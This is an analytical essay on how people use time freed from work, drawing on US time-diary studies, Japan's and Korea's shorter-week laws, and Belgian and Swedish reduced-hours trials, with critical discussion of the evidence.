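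Even that rise in child care may partly come from a change in the survey. The 2003 interviewers paid special attention to child care, and the time recorded for working women rose from 3.1 hours a week in 1993 to 5.7 in 2003. A separate study that asked children to keep diaries found that their time with parents rose by no more than half an hour a week over a similar period.

Aguiar and Hurst suspected that other errors had led them to understate the gain in leisure. Interviewers cannot reach people who are away on vacation, so diaries miss some of the most leisurely weeks of the year. People also usually record on-the-job leisure, such as browsing the web at a desk, as work. But in another survey, Aguiar and Hurst found no strong upward trend in vacations among employed men, so missing vacations probably doesn't affect the estimate much.

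### The longer view

Researchers disagree most about the change over the whole century. Ramey and Francis (2009), in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, estimated that Americans aged 14 and over had gained only about four hours of leisure a week since 1900. No national diary survey exists for the early decades, so they based their estimates for those years on employment records, the censuses, school attendance and small studies of housewives. They calculated that extreme assumptions could lower their leisure figure for the early 1900s by three hours a week or raise it by at least two.

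The average worker's week fell from 53 hours in 1900 to fewer than 38 in 2005, but work per person fell by only five to seven hours because more of the population had jobs. Teenagers and young adults worked much less but spent most of the freed time in school, which Ramey and Francis do not count as leisure. Women's housework fell, men's rose, and the average for everyone fell by half an hour a week. Appliances made housework less exhausting but did not necessarily reduce the time it took.

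The gains were also uneven by age. People over 65 had 14 more hours of leisure a week in 2005 than in 1900. Those aged 25 to 54 gained five hours by 1980 but had lost them all by 2005. Someone born in 2000 could expect almost 50 percent more leisure over a lifetime than someone born in 1890, and nearly all of the increase came from living longer.

These figures count against Keynes's prediction about leisure. By the time of the study, American productivity was already 5.6 times its 1930 level, within the range he expected, but leisure had risen by only 3 percent.

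Ramey and Francis found a smaller increase in leisure since 1965 than Aguiar and Hurst did, for three reasons. They treated most child care as housework, did not count lunch at work as work in the early years, and took hours of paid work from household surveys instead of diaries. The use of surveys is questionable because people tend to overstate their working hours when they estimate a typical week. However, Aguiar and Hurst found similar trends in surveys and diaries, even though the levels differed, so this choice probably matters less than how child care and lunch are classified.

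### The education gap

The two sides agree that leisure became much more unequal. The table gives hours per week from Aguiar and Hurst's 2008 study, including sleep, meals and grooming.

| Years of schooling | Men 1965 | Men 1985 | Men 2003–05 | Women 1965 | Women 1985 | Women 2003–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 12 | 104.3 | 104.9 | 113.0 | 105.7 | 113.2 | 111.0 |
| 12 (high school) | 101.2 | 107.3 | 107.9 | 101.2 | 108.4 | 106.0 |
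| 13–15 | 98.6 | 104.1 | 104.4 | 101.0 | 105.8 | 102.8 |
| 16 or more (college) | 101.9 | 105.8 | 99.7 | 100.4 | 105.5 | 100.2 |

In 1965, men who had not finished high school had 2.4 more hours of leisure a week than male college graduates. By 2003–05 the gap was 13 hours. Ramey's corrections lowered the figures for both groups but left the gap almost as wide. Rising college attendance alone does not explain the gap, since men without a high school diploma made up 13 percent of the sample in 1985 and 12 percent in 2003–05, and college graduates made up about 30 percent in both periods.

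Much of the leisure that less educated men gained was probably unwelcome. Among men with 12 years of schooling or fewer, the share with a job fell from 89 percent in 1985 to 83 percent in 2003–05, and Aguiar and Hurst attribute two-thirds of the group's added leisure to changes in employment. But these changes explain less than half of the growth in the leisure gap between more and less educated men, partly because more educated men were losing leisure for other reasons.

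Men with the same employment status also came to use their time differently depending on their education. In 1985, education made little difference to how much leisure men with jobs had. Twenty years later, less educated men with jobs had 4 more hours of leisure a week than more educated ones, and among men without jobs the difference was 10 hours. More educated men without jobs spent more time than less educated ones looking for work or training, doing housework, caring for children and taking part in religious or civic life.

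Even when people with different amounts of education had similar amounts of leisure, they used it differently. In 1985, men with a high school education or less watched 17 hours of television a week and read for 2, while men with more schooling watched 13 hours and read for more than 4. Aguiar and Hurst suggest that people with different amounts of education may simply have different preferences. That is possible, but education is also related to income, health, neighborhood and friends' habits, and time diaries cannot separate their effects.

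### Since 2003

The government has run the same survey every year since 2003, which makes changes in Americans' leisure easier to see. Over the decade to 2025, time spent on games and leisure computing rose by 12 minutes a day and face-to-face socializing fell by 6 minutes, while television remained half of all leisure time. Reading began to decline earlier. Men aged 21 to 65 read for 3.1 hours a week in 1985, or about 27 minutes a day. In 2025, people aged 15 and over averaged 16 minutes a day. The two figures cover different people, and the earlier one includes personal mail, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

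More choice may also help explain why people with more leisure than their parents still say they feel rushed. Aguiar and Hurst draw on Linder's argument that higher wages make each idle hour cost more in lost pay, and extend it to the choice among leisure activities. Watching one program meant missing little when there were three television channels, but now it means missing hundreds of other programs and games. They also point out that stress may have nothing to do with time, since worries about a job or a medical bill continue during free time.

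### Leisure luxuries and the marginal hour

The history of television suggests that people don't divide extra leisure in the same proportions as the leisure they already have. The idea of a leisure luxury comes from the study of household budgets, where an Engel curve shows how spending on a good such as food changes with income. Aguiar and colleagues drew the same kind of curve for time, showing how minutes in an activity change with total leisure. The curve's slope gives the activity's elasticity, such as the 2.48 for young men's recreational computing.

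The rule for the marginal hour follows from the definition. If a person spends *h* hours on an activity out of *H* hours of leisure, its elasticity *e* is the percentage change in *h* divided by the percentage change in *H*:

*e* = (Δ*h* / *h*) ÷ (Δ*H* / *H*)

Rearranging gives the part of each added hour that goes to the activity:

Δ*h* / Δ*H* = *e* × (*h* / *H*)

So an activity's share of the marginal hour equals its share of average leisure multiplied by its elasticity. Because these shares of the marginal hour must sum to 100 percent, the elasticities must average 1 when weighted by time. If any activity has an elasticity above 1, at least one other must be below 1.

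Suppose, for illustration, that one activity makes up half of a person's leisure and has an elasticity of 1. It takes half of a freed hour, or 30 minutes. Another makes up 12 percent and has an elasticity of 2, so it takes 24 percent, or about 14 minutes. Everything else, which was 38 percent of leisure, gets the remaining 16 minutes, about 7 fewer than 38 percent of the hour. The first two shares are close to those of television and of games and computers in 2025, but the elasticities are invented.

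The rule works best for small changes in leisure, such as a shorter commute, and less well for large ones, such as a lost job. If the person's leisure doubled and the elasticity stayed at 2, time in the second activity would quadruple, taking up 36 percent of the added hours instead of 24 percent. An elasticity estimated from ordinary differences between groups also may not hold over so large a change.

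The model also assumes that the activities themselves stay the same. Television took about two-thirds of the leisure Americans gained after 1965, but in 1985 it made up only about 42 percent of men's leisure on the narrowest definition. The ratio of these shares gives an apparent elasticity of about 1.6, well above the 1.19 that Aguiar and colleagues estimated for young men's television. Part of the difference probably comes from television getting better, since the number of programs rose greatly. A forecast based on today's products would miss such improvements, and researchers who have applied the model to ChatGPT face the same difficulty.

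### Video games and young men's work

Aguiar and colleagues used this difficulty to measure how much games had improved. They treated any growth in playing time beyond what they would expect from extra leisure alone as a sign of better games.

The argument that better games lead people to work less depends on computing being a luxury, meaning an activity people can keep doing as their free time grows. When a luxury improves, each extra hour off becomes worth more, so a job has to pay more to compete. People tire of most other activities fairly quickly, so improving them does little to make an extra free hour more attractive.

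The estimate that better games lowered young men's working hours by 2 percent comes from the final version of the study. In a 2017 version, Aguiar and colleagues gave a range of 1.5 to 3.0 percent, which they described as 38 to 79 percent of the difference between the fall in young men's hours and the fall in older men's. According to the appendix, they left out full-time students aged 24 and under, so the result does not simply reflect more young men going to college.

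A figure as high as 79 percent applies only to the gap between younger and older men, which was much smaller than the total fall in hours. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that argued in a reply that more gaming doesn't mean less work, reports that yearly hours among young men without a college degree fell from 1,801 in 2000 to 1,559 in 2015, a drop of 13 percent. The periods and groups differ, but on these figures an effect of 2 or 3 percent would leave most of the decline to other causes, such as weak demand for less skilled workers.

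The timing is also evidence against giving games too large a role. Men's employment had been falling for decades before modern games existed, and the whole decline in the average man's core working hours between 1965 and 2003 came before 1985. Better entertainment also cannot be the full explanation, because everyone can buy the same games. In 2008, Aguiar and Hurst raised the same problem about television, asking why more educated men had not responded to better programs as less educated men had.

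It is also hard to tell whether young men work less because they would rather play, or play more because nobody offers them shifts. If men play more because they are lonely or discouraged, the method would wrongly attribute the increase to better games. The 2 percent estimate is therefore more doubtful than the finding that computing takes a large share of young men's extra leisure, which holds whether or not they chose the extra time.

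## Japan and Korea: laws that shortened the working week

Americans' leisure grew over decades in which wages, appliances and television also changed, so it is hard to tell how people would have used the extra hours if nothing else had changed. Someone who cooked less in 2003 than in 1965 may have wanted more leisure, or may have bought a microwave. A law that cuts working hours within a few years is a better test because household technology changes much less in that time. Most of the difference between time diaries from before and after the law should therefore come from the shorter hours. The cut is also permanent, which gives people a reason to change their habits. The extra hour when the clocks go back in autumn gives them no such reason, and they spend a disproportionate share of it asleep.

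Such a test needs large diary surveys from before and after the reform. When Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh wrote *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time* (2011), they knew of only two countries that had them, Japan and Korea. They concede that the laws may have reflected a growing wish for time off, but consider this irrelevant because working hours fell either way. It may matter when applying the results to other countries, though, because people who campaign for a shorter week because they want to rest may use it differently from people whose hours fall for some other reason.

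### The two reforms

*Does Labor Legislation Benefit Workers?* (Hamermesh, Kawaguchi and Lee, 2014) reports that concern about death from overwork, *karoshi* in Japanese, helped bring about both laws. Each law lowered the standard week, the number of hours after which an employer has to pay an overtime premium, but did not ban long hours.

Japan's standard working week fell from 48 hours to 46 in April 1988, 44 in April 1991 and 40 in April 1994. Small firms and industries with long hours had exemptions, most of which ended by March 1997. The overtime premium was 25 percent.

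Korea cut its working week from 44 hours to 40 and moved to a five-day week at the same time. Banks switched in 2002. The law applied to workplaces with at least 1,000 employees from July 2004 and expanded each year to smaller ones, reaching those with at least 20 employees in 2008. Workplaces with 5 to 19 employees followed in 2011. The law also cut the overtime premium from 50 percent to 25 percent for the first four hours of overtime.

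Employers in both countries mostly cut Saturday work. Opening an office or factory for a day has fixed costs, so closing on Saturday saves more than sending everyone home 40 minutes early. Workers therefore gained a free half-day or full day, and for many of them it fell on the same day.

### What the diaries recorded

Japan has run a diary survey every five years since 1976, with between 175,000 and 190,000 people in most rounds. Korea's survey began in 1999 with more than 40,000 people and had about 20,000 by 2009. Participants in both surveys record two consecutive days in slots of 10 or 15 minutes. The Korean rounds of 1999, 2004 and 2009 fell before Korea's reform, at its start and near its end. For Japan, Lee and colleagues compared 1991, when the reform there had begun but had so far had little effect, with the average of 1996, 2001 and 2006.

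The study sorted activities into four groups: work (including commuting, job search and study), household production, personal care (including sleep and meals) and leisure. The average adult's working time fell by 37 minutes a day in each country. About half of that came from changes in the population, such as aging, and adjusting for them leaves a fall of 18 minutes in each. Men's working time fell by 25 minutes a day in Japan and 32 in Korea, while women's fell by 10 in Japan and not at all in Korea. On Saturdays, men worked over an hour less in Japan and nearly two hours less in Korea, but weekday hours barely changed.

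| Change in minutes a day, after adjustment | Japan | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Work, commuting and study | −18 | −18 |
| Household production | +1 | −12 |
| Personal care, including sleep and meals | +6 | +44 |
| Leisure | +11 | −13 |

In Japan, nearly two-thirds of the freed time went to leisure. Television accounted for 8 minutes a day of that added leisure, or roughly two-thirds, which is about its share of Americans' added leisure after 1965. The Japanese diary groups television with radio and reading, so the 8 minutes may include some of both.

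In Korea, all of the freed time went to personal care. Over half of the 44 extra minutes went to washing and grooming, and another fifth to snacks and drinks. Only 3 minutes went to sleep or naps, and people spent 2 minutes less eating with their families.

Household production did not rise in either country, but it changed differently for men and women. Japanese men did about 9 minutes more a day and Japanese women 7 minutes less. Men's share in Japan had already been growing at a similar rate since 1976, so the law may have had little to do with this shift. Korean women did 30 minutes less, and Korean men's time hardly changed.

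The increase in personal care in Korea is hard to attribute to the law. It was more than twice the time freed from work, and it was as large for women, whose work did not fall, as for men. The Korean diary also went from 125 activity codes to 144 over the decade, and the 2009 round collected diaries in March as well as the usual September. Changes like these could easily move minutes from one category to another. Lee and colleagues advise against making much of the contrast between Japanese leisure and Korean personal care, because the two countries classify activities differently.

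The timing also raises doubts about the laws' effect. Koreans' work fell by 18 minutes, but 16 of those minutes had gone by September 2004, two months after the law first applied to the largest workplaces. The fall in Saturday work fits the law's timing better, at 43 minutes up to 2004 and another 36 up to 2009. In Japan, leisure grew by 30 minutes a day between 1976 and 1991, when working time hardly changed, so some of the later growth might have happened without a law.

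### The workers whose hours the laws changed

*A Gift of Time* (Kawaguchi, Lee and Hamermesh, 2012) uses the same surveys to separate the law's effect from the trend. Each survey covers different people, so the paper compares groups defined by sex, age and education instead of following individuals. It estimates from the pre-reform survey how likely each group was to work the hours that the law would make more expensive (43 to 48 a week in Japan, 41 to 44 in Korea), then tests whether groups with a higher likelihood changed their time use more. The table shows the difference on Saturdays between two groups whose likelihood differs by ten percentage points.

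| Difference in minutes on a Saturday | Japan, 1986–96 | Korea, 1999–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Work, commuting and study | −37 | −59 |
| Household production | +3 | +26 |
| Personal care, including sleep and meals | +8 | +9 |
| Leisure | +25 | +24 |

In Japan, about two-thirds of the freed time went to leisure and a tenth to household production, which supports the earlier result. The Japanese result also passed a placebo test. In the decade before the reform, the groups the law later affected most were not cutting their Saturday work faster than others, and in the decade after it, being more affected was only weakly related to such cuts.

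In Korea, however, household production took 44 percent of the freed Saturday time, although the country as a whole was doing less of it. Koreans who gained a free Saturday may have done more at home while some other change reduced everyone's household production. In a simulation by Kawaguchi and colleagues, based on a model of people's preferences, Koreans respond to 104 fewer minutes of Saturday work by adding 45 minutes of household production, but a shift unrelated to working hours removes 37 of those minutes. The researchers suggest that the spread of child-care centers might explain this shift. Although they conclude that the net effect on household production was close to zero, the 45-minute increase is more relevant for predicting what a person does with a free day.

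*Parents' Work Hours and Childcare Decisions*, which also uses Korea's step-by-step reforms, finds that parents spent less on paid child care when the reforms cut fathers' hours, but that their spending did not change when the reforms cut mothers' hours.

The Korean estimates seem too large. The law lowered the standard week by four hours, but the estimates imply that someone certain to be affected would work almost ten hours less on a Saturday and about 25 hours less a week. No group was anywhere near certain to be affected, so these figures extrapolate far beyond the data, but they still suggest that the groups most exposed to the law were also changing for other reasons. Korea has no diaries from before 1999, so the placebo test is impossible there.

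Kawaguchi and colleagues could also study married couples because the surveys covered every adult in a household on the same day. They found little sign that one spouse's shorter hours changed how the other divided time between chores, rest and leisure.

### Whether people were more satisfied

Hamermesh, Kawaguchi and Lee used the same kind of comparison to study life satisfaction, which people rated on a five-point scale in separate surveys. Average satisfaction fell in both countries over the reform period, but it fell slightly less among the people most likely to be affected. Moving from low to high exposure (two standard deviations) raised relative satisfaction by 0.07 standard deviations for Japanese men, 0.16 for Japanese women, 0.05 for Korean men and 0.02 for Korean women. Only the results for Japanese women and Korean men were statistically significant.

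A Korean survey that follows the same people over time showed a similar result. People who had worked overtime in 1999 were 0.13 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives in 2009 than similar people who had not. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant in both 2007, when the law was still being phased in, and 2010. Hamermesh and colleagues take this as a reason to match the survey date to the law's timetable, but an effect that appears in one year and fades in the next is not strong evidence.

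*Differential impacts of reduced worktime on work-life balance in Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used the same panel to compare full-time workers in workplaces the law had reached with those in workplaces it had not. The share satisfied with their jobs rose by 4.2 percentage points. The share satisfied with their leisure rose significantly only among women, by 2.4 points from a base of about 20 percent.

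Some benefits may take years to appear. 고 and 정 (2023), in *근로시간 단축과 삶의 만족* ("Shorter working hours and life satisfaction"), found that the 40-hour week raised Korean workers' job satisfaction immediately and improved their life satisfaction somewhat in the long run, mostly in the large firms that the law reached first. This pattern fits Keynes's view that people need practice at leisure, though it could also reflect differences between large and small firms.

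### How far the results apply elsewhere

The law probably does not account for the whole fall in recorded work. Recorded work fell by 18 minutes a day, or about two hours a week, for the average Korean adult, including people without jobs, but Kim and colleagues found that the law cut a full-time worker's week by only one hour. Their figure could be too low if small firms shortened their weeks early to keep up with large ones. The diary figure could be too high because it includes study, and the surveys cover everyone from the age of 15, including students whose schools also moved to a five-day week.

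Japan's reform also overlapped with the economic stagnation of the 1990s, which may have made a cheap pastime like television more attractive. Korea was recovering from the Asian financial crisis, and unemployment fell from 6.3 percent in 1999 to 3.6 percent in 2009. A recovery would normally raise working hours, so it cannot explain why Korean hours fell.

People in both countries also worked long hours before the reforms. The average adult then spent about 350 minutes a day on work, commuting and study, compared with 255 in the United States and 198 in Germany in the 2000s. Tired people who gain a free Saturday may mostly want to rest, while someone who already works 35 hours a week might use an extra free day differently.

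Finally, the surveys predate the widespread use of smartphones. *A longitudinal study on changes in weekend leisure time by age groups* (Cha, 2024) reports that in 1999 the Korean diaries had no codes for internet searches or watching video on a phone, and that these were added later. In Cha's data, weekend media use among urban Koreans aged 20 to 39 fell from 175 minutes a day in 1999 to 139 in 2009, even as Saturdays became free, while games and play rose from 14 minutes to 28 and sport from 14 to 20. Media use then rose back to 169 minutes by 2019. It remained the largest use of weekend leisure in every age group throughout.

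### Korea since 2018

Korea shortened the working week again from July 2018, lowering the legal maximum, including overtime, from 68 hours to 52. Firms with at least 300 employees had to comply first, those with 50 or more from January 2020, and those with 5 or more from July 2021.

The cap freed little time. Carcillo, Hijzen and Thewissen (2023), in *The Limitations of Overtime Limits to Reduce Long Working Hours*, compared large firms with firms of 100 to 299 employees that did not yet have to comply. The cap reduced the share of employees working more than 52 hours by 1.2 percentage points, from about 13 percent. But more employees moved from exactly 40 hours to between 41 and 52, probably to take over some of the work, and average hours did not fall. Kang and Park (2023), in *Effects of the 52-hour Workweek Policy on Working Hours and Employment*, estimated that it reduced working time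 by 0.7 to 1.6 hours a month, or at most about three minutes a day.

*Intended and Unintended Consequences of a New Limit on Working Hours* reports more positive effects, with covered employees working less and spending substantially more on leisure each month. But leisure spending is a poor guide to how people use their time, because a weekend trip costs far more per hour than an evening of television.

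Korea's latest time-diary survey, from 2024, shows a larger change than the cap could have produced. Leisure rose by 21 minutes from 2019, to 5 hours and 8 minutes a day, and media use accounted for 17 of those minutes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Statistics Korea Releases 'Time Use Survey Results'*. Sleep fell by 8 minutes, its first fall since the survey began. Household labor fell by 5 minutes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Data and Statistics Releases 2024 Household Production Satellite Account*. The pandemic came between the two surveys, so these figures don't show why Koreans' days changed.

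Song (2025), in *South Koreans are sleeping less, spending more time on screen*, reports that free time spent on phones, tablets and computers rose from 36 to 68 minutes a day. That 32-minute increase is larger than the increase in total leisure, so much of the time on devices probably replaced television or other pastimes.

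## Belgium and Sweden: shorter weeks recorded in time diaries

The Japanese and Korean surveys covered different people each time, but a workplace trial can follow the same people when their week gets shorter. Most trials rely on questionnaires, but a Belgian and a Swedish trial also had staff keep time diaries. Workers in both kept their full pay, so they could afford the same things as before.

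### Thirty hours at Femma

Femma is a Flemish women's organization with about 730 local groups, whose volunteers run about 30,000 activities a year. It also campaigns for a shorter working week as a way to share paid and unpaid work more equally between women and men. Throughout 2019, it cut its full-time week from 36 hours to 30. It made up about 70 percent of the lost hours through new hires, longer contracts and outside contractors, which cost about €230,000. It relied on better organization for the rest.

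Femma and researchers from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel published the results in *Action Research Report 30-hour working week* (de Vooght, Lievens and colleagues). Staff kept diaries for seven consecutive days each March and October in 2018 and 2019. For each activity they noted the times, anything else they were doing, who was with them, why they did it and how satisfying it was. A fifth round, in March 2020, would have shown what people kept up after going back to 36 hours, but Belgium's first Covid lockdown began while they were filling in their diaries.

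Not everyone gained six hours, because staff over 50 already worked 34 hours a week, those over 55 worked 32, and most part-timers kept their hours and got a raise instead. The clearest results come from the roughly 24 people who went from 36 hours to 30. Most of them were aged 36 to 45. Eight had no children at home, eight had a youngest child aged 7 or under, and eight had a youngest child aged 8 to 18. All but one of Femma's staff were women, and about 80 percent had a degree.

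### What staff wanted and what they did

Femma prepared its staff for the extra time with an exercise called "design your own 30-hour working week," workshops on keeping a planning journal and a study day on how to deal with time. Few employers have come closer to the "mild preparations" for leisure that Keynes recommended. Staff whose hours were about to fall also said which activities they wanted more time for, and during 2019 they said which ones they felt they were spending more time on.

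| Activity | Wanted more time for it (%) | Felt they spent more time on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal relaxation | 83 | 43 |
| Sport and exercise | 70 | 34 |
| Time with partner | 63 | 25 |
| Children's school life | 37 | 41 |
| Household work | 25 | 29 |
| Informal care | 20 | 31 |

People spent less time than they had wished on the things they wanted most, and more on caring and housework. They had partly foreseen this, since they expected less time for sport and relaxation than they hoped for. One woman, who had planned to sing, volunteer, read, rest and spend more time with her son, said, "You just don't get all that stuffed into one extra day."

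In these answers, "more" could mean ten minutes or three hours, but the diaries show how much time was involved. The table gives the average change from the two weeks in 2018 to the two in 2019, for the staff who went from 36 hours to 30 and for part-timers who had worked 26 hours or fewer.

| Change in hours and minutes a week | Staff cut from 36 to 30 hours | Part-timers on 26 hours or fewer |
|---|---|---|
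| Paid work | −4:55 | −1:31 |
| Work-related travel | −2:38 | −0:23 |
| Household work and shopping | +2:40 | +2:52 |
| Personal care, food and drink | +1:26 | −1:27 |
| Leisure and media | +1:20 | −1:58 |
| Child care | +0:28 | +0:09 |
| Social contacts, volunteering and unpaid help | +0:23 | −0:28 |
| Sleep and rest | +0:08 | +3:25 |
| Everything else | +1:06 | −0:40 |

The report gives the travel time staff saved each week as 2 hours 18 minutes in its text but 2 hours 38 minutes in its table. The table is probably right, because its figure brings the total freed time to 7 hours 33 minutes, which nearly matches the 7 hours 31 minutes added to other activities.

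About a third of the freed time came from traveling less, since many staff commuted to Brussels from all over Flanders. Paid work fell by about an hour less than planned. Managers in particular found it hard to keep to 30 hours.

A little over a third of the freed time went to household work, about a fifth to meals and personal care, and slightly less than a fifth to leisure and media. Cooking and washing up took 53 minutes, about a third of the extra household time. Cleaning, shopping and household paperwork came next, at just under half an hour each.

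Some staff also moved chores from the weekend to their day off. When she worked 36 hours a week, one single woman who lived with her father did housework all weekend. When she worked 30 hours, she did the cleaning, shopping, laundry and ironing on Fridays and had time for outings or a book on Saturday. Weekly totals cannot show this benefit, because moving an hour of ironing from Saturday to Friday doesn't change them.

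### Part-timers as a comparison

Femma had no randomly chosen control group. In *An organizational working time reduction and its impact on three domains*, Mullens and Laurijssen (2024) treat the part-timers as a partial substitute, since their contracted hours mostly did not change. Most of the part-timers were over 55 and had no children at home, so they are a poor match, but their results cast doubt on the housework finding. Their household work rose by 2 hours 52 minutes, slightly more than that of the staff whose working week was cut by six hours. An intermediate group, who had worked 28 to 34 hours, added 2 hours 3 minutes. If the shorter week had caused the increase, the people who gained the most time should have added the most housework.

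Leisure and media time, however, fell in both of the other groups, so the rise of 1 hour 20 minutes among those whose week was shortened may understate the effect. Subtracting the part-timers' changes would make leisure and personal care the main uses of the freed time and leave almost nothing for housework. But there were only 16 part-timers, mostly of a different generation, so that calculation is no more reliable than simply comparing 2018 with 2019. The safest conclusion is that the freed time went partly to chores and partly to leisure and meals, in proportions that cannot be determined from Femma's data.

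Leisure hardly changed across the whole staff. Mullens and Laurijssen report 2.7 hours a day in both 2018 rounds, then 2.6 and 2.7 hours in the two 2019 rounds.

### Hobbies for some and television for others

The people whose working week fell from 36 hours to 30 used their extra leisure very differently depending on whether they had children at home. The table shows the change for each group.

| Change in hours and minutes a week | No children at home | Youngest child 0–7 | Youngest child 8–18 |
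|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and games | +3:28 | +0:03 | −0:59 |
| Television and video | +0:49 | +1:06 | +1:16 |
| Reading | +0:17 | +0:21 | +1:38 |
| Internet and computer | −0:15 | +0:54 | +0:19 |
| Relaxing and doing nothing | −0:15 | +0:15 | +0:28 |
| Sport and exercise | −0:06 | +0:08 | −0:02 |
| Outings and recreational sport | −0:35 | −1:07 | −0:09 |
| Talking, visiting and private messages | −2:38 | +2:10 | +1:29 |

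Staff without children at home nearly tripled their time on hobbies, from 1 hour 49 minutes a week to 5 hours 17 minutes. They spent only about a fifth of their added leisure on television, whereas Americans spent two-thirds of theirs on it after 1965. According to de Vooght and colleagues, people mostly spent more time on hobbies they already had and did not necessarily start new ones. This fits the idea that people who already have an absorbing pursuit can put extra hours into it.

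But this group had only eight people, so an average gain of 3 hours 28 minutes a week adds up to about 28 hours. Two people who each spent 14 more hours could account for all of it.

Parents of young children recorded two more hours a week of television and internet use, but their total leisure rose by only about an hour and a quarter, and they spent less time on outings and going out. Some of the increase in screen time may come from better recording, since their internet use as a main activity was 3 minutes a week in 2018, which is implausibly low for people in their thirties with smartphones. They also slept 45 minutes more and spent 1 hour 8 minutes more raising and guiding their children, so they didn't simply replace work with screens.

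Time spent on sport barely changed in any group, although 70 percent of staff had wanted to do more. Sport takes energy and planning, and often a class at a fixed time, while people can watch television once the children are in bed. Staff may also have been reluctant to take up something new because the shorter week was due to end after twelve months, and De Vooght and colleagues acknowledge that people probably don't make long-term commitments for a single year. Most pursuits that Stebbins would call serious leisure take longer than that to become rewarding.

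The children noticed the shorter week less than their parents did. Researchers interviewed six children of staff, aged 8 to 17 at the start. Two said it made a big difference, for example by letting them go home from day care earlier. The other four noticed little or no change.

### More free time or a greater feeling of it

Staff whose working week was cut from 36 hours to 30 gained only 11 minutes of leisure a day, but they felt much freer. Their score for pressure during free time fell from about 62 out of 100 in 2018 to about 48 in 2019, and they rated their use of the freed time at more than 7.5 out of 10.

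One explanation is that other tasks interrupted their leisure less often. Leisure that they did not combine with another activity rose by 2 hours 33 minutes a week, almost twice as much as leisure overall. An hour of reading is more restful if the reader isn't also minding a toddler. Staff did not become less busy in every way, though. According to the report's text, they combined chores with other tasks less often, but its table shows that they did so more often for most chores.

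Mullens and Laurijssen found that staff reported less conflict between work and family when they felt they had enough free time. Changes in the leisure hours recorded in their diaries made no clear difference to that conflict. On a scale from 0 to 10, conflict among those who had worked 36 hours was about 2.3 points lower during the trial than in March 2018. But almost half of that drop had appeared by October 2018, when everyone was still working 36 hours.

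Staff may have felt better before the change because they were looking forward to it, or because of the workshops. De Vooght and colleagues also mention the Hawthorne effect, in which people respond to being studied as well as to the change itself. Femma's staff were testing a policy that their employer campaigns for, which is a reason to give their satisfaction scores less weight. The diaries are probably less affected, since people are unlikely to overstate their television viewing to help a campaign.

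Some of the freed time also came out of leisure at work. Of those who had worked 36 hours, 35 percent said they took fewer breaks and 73 percent said they spoke to some colleagues less. A diary that counts a chat at the coffee machine as work would record the free Friday as a gain but not the lost conversations as a loss. One woman missed the half days she used to spend reading about a subject that interested her.

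### A whole day or shorter days

Femma let its staff choose how to take the reduction, which few employers do. Of 39 people, 21 chose four days of seven and a half hours and three chose five days of six hours. Four settled on a fixed mix of longer and shorter days, five varied their hours from week to week, and six had other arrangements. Wednesday and Friday were the most popular days off. Mullens and Glorieux (2024), in *Reducing working hours*, likewise report a clear preference for a whole day off, and that the choice depended mostly on circumstances at work and at home and could change over time. One mother switched from five short days to four longer ones during the year.

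A whole day off also saves a commute, unlike a shorter day. One employee said that shorter days would only free up "little pieces" of time, which other things would fill. She said she would be tempted to finish a task and never take the time off. She also found it easier to tell people that she didn't work on Fridays than that she stopped at half past three.

But other people are usually at work on a Friday. Among those who went from 36 hours to 30, the share of social time spent with friends fell from 47 to 42 percent, while the shares with children and other family rose. Those without children at home spent 2 hours 38 minutes less a week on social contacts, though there were only eight of them, so this could be chance. A weekday off seems to suit chores, hobbies and family better than friendships, unless friends have the same day off.

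Shorter days may suit people in physically tiring jobs better. In *Experiences of reduced work hours for nurses and assistant nurses*, an interview study at a surgical department, many staff said that shorter shifts and longer gaps between them helped them recover. One who had previously worked part-time, with fewer but longer days, now worked more days a week but felt less need for long weekends to rest. Femma's employees mostly did office work, often from home, so their preference may not apply to hospital staff.

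### A permanent 32-hour week

Femma went back to a 36-hour week in 2020 and adopted a permanent 32-hour week in January 2022. Staff could take one full day or two half days off each week but could no longer spread the reduction over five days. The share of staff working four eight-hour days rose from 79 percent in March 2022 to 89 percent in October 2023, according to de Vooght, Lievens and Mullens in *Report 32h working week*.

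Staff continued to feel better about their free time. Full-time staff rated whether they had enough of it at 3.6 out of 7 in 2018, 4.5 in 2019 and 4.6 in both 2022 and 2023. Their score for pressure during free time also stayed close to its 2019 level. De Vooght and colleagues conclude that staff had not simply grown used to the shorter week, and that being studied does not seem to explain the benefits. The first conclusion is reasonable, although the staff had partly changed since 2018 and nobody surveyed them in 2021, just before the change. The second is weaker, because staff still knew that researchers were following them.

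The researchers used only questionnaires this time because diaries were too time-consuming for everyone. A permanent shorter week would have been the best opportunity to see whether people took up lasting pursuits once they knew their free day would continue, but the researchers would have needed diaries to find out.

The questionnaires do suggest that household work became less equal. Staff with a partner estimated that they did 66 percent of the couple's household organizing in 2022 and 76 percent in 2023. Their estimated share of the laundry rose from 69 to 74 percent and of child care from 59 to 65 percent. The partners did not answer the survey, so these may be changes in perception. But a real change is plausible, because a woman who is home on Friday while her partner is at work is the obvious person to do the washing. Femma wants a shorter week partly to promote equality, but it could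 shorten only its own employees' hours, not their partners'.

### The Swedish trial

Siri Jakobsson Störe, who worked on a newer study of shorter hours, says in AlphaGalileo's *Connection Between Reduced Working Hours, Improved Health, and Increased Work Ability* that many such studies are small and lack a control group, and that the participating organizations have often volunteered. Femma also volunteered, and its trial was small, with only an improvised comparison with part-timers. The Swedish trial, which the government commissioned and the National Institute for Working Life ran in 2005 and 2006, was larger and had a control group.

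The researchers recruited 33 public workplaces in social services, technical services, care and call centers, and randomly assigned them to a shorter week or to normal hours. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review, classes this as a cluster randomized trial, which randomizes whole groups instead of individuals. Seventeen workplaces cut full-time hours by 25 percent for 18 months, from about 39 hours a week to 29. The trial paid for replacement staff so that workers did not have to do the same work in fewer hours. The other 16 workplaces kept normal hours as the control group, including one that had to join that group because it could not recruit replacements.

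Participants agreed in writing not to take other paid work in their free time. This makes the trial a cleaner test of how people use time off, but in ordinary life some people would take a second job.

Participants kept week-long diaries before the cut, about nine months into it and at 18 months. For each half hour between 6 a.m. and 1 a.m., they chose whichever of 13 listed activities had taken the most time. The analysis covered 636 full-time workers, 370 of them on shorter hours, and three-quarters were women.

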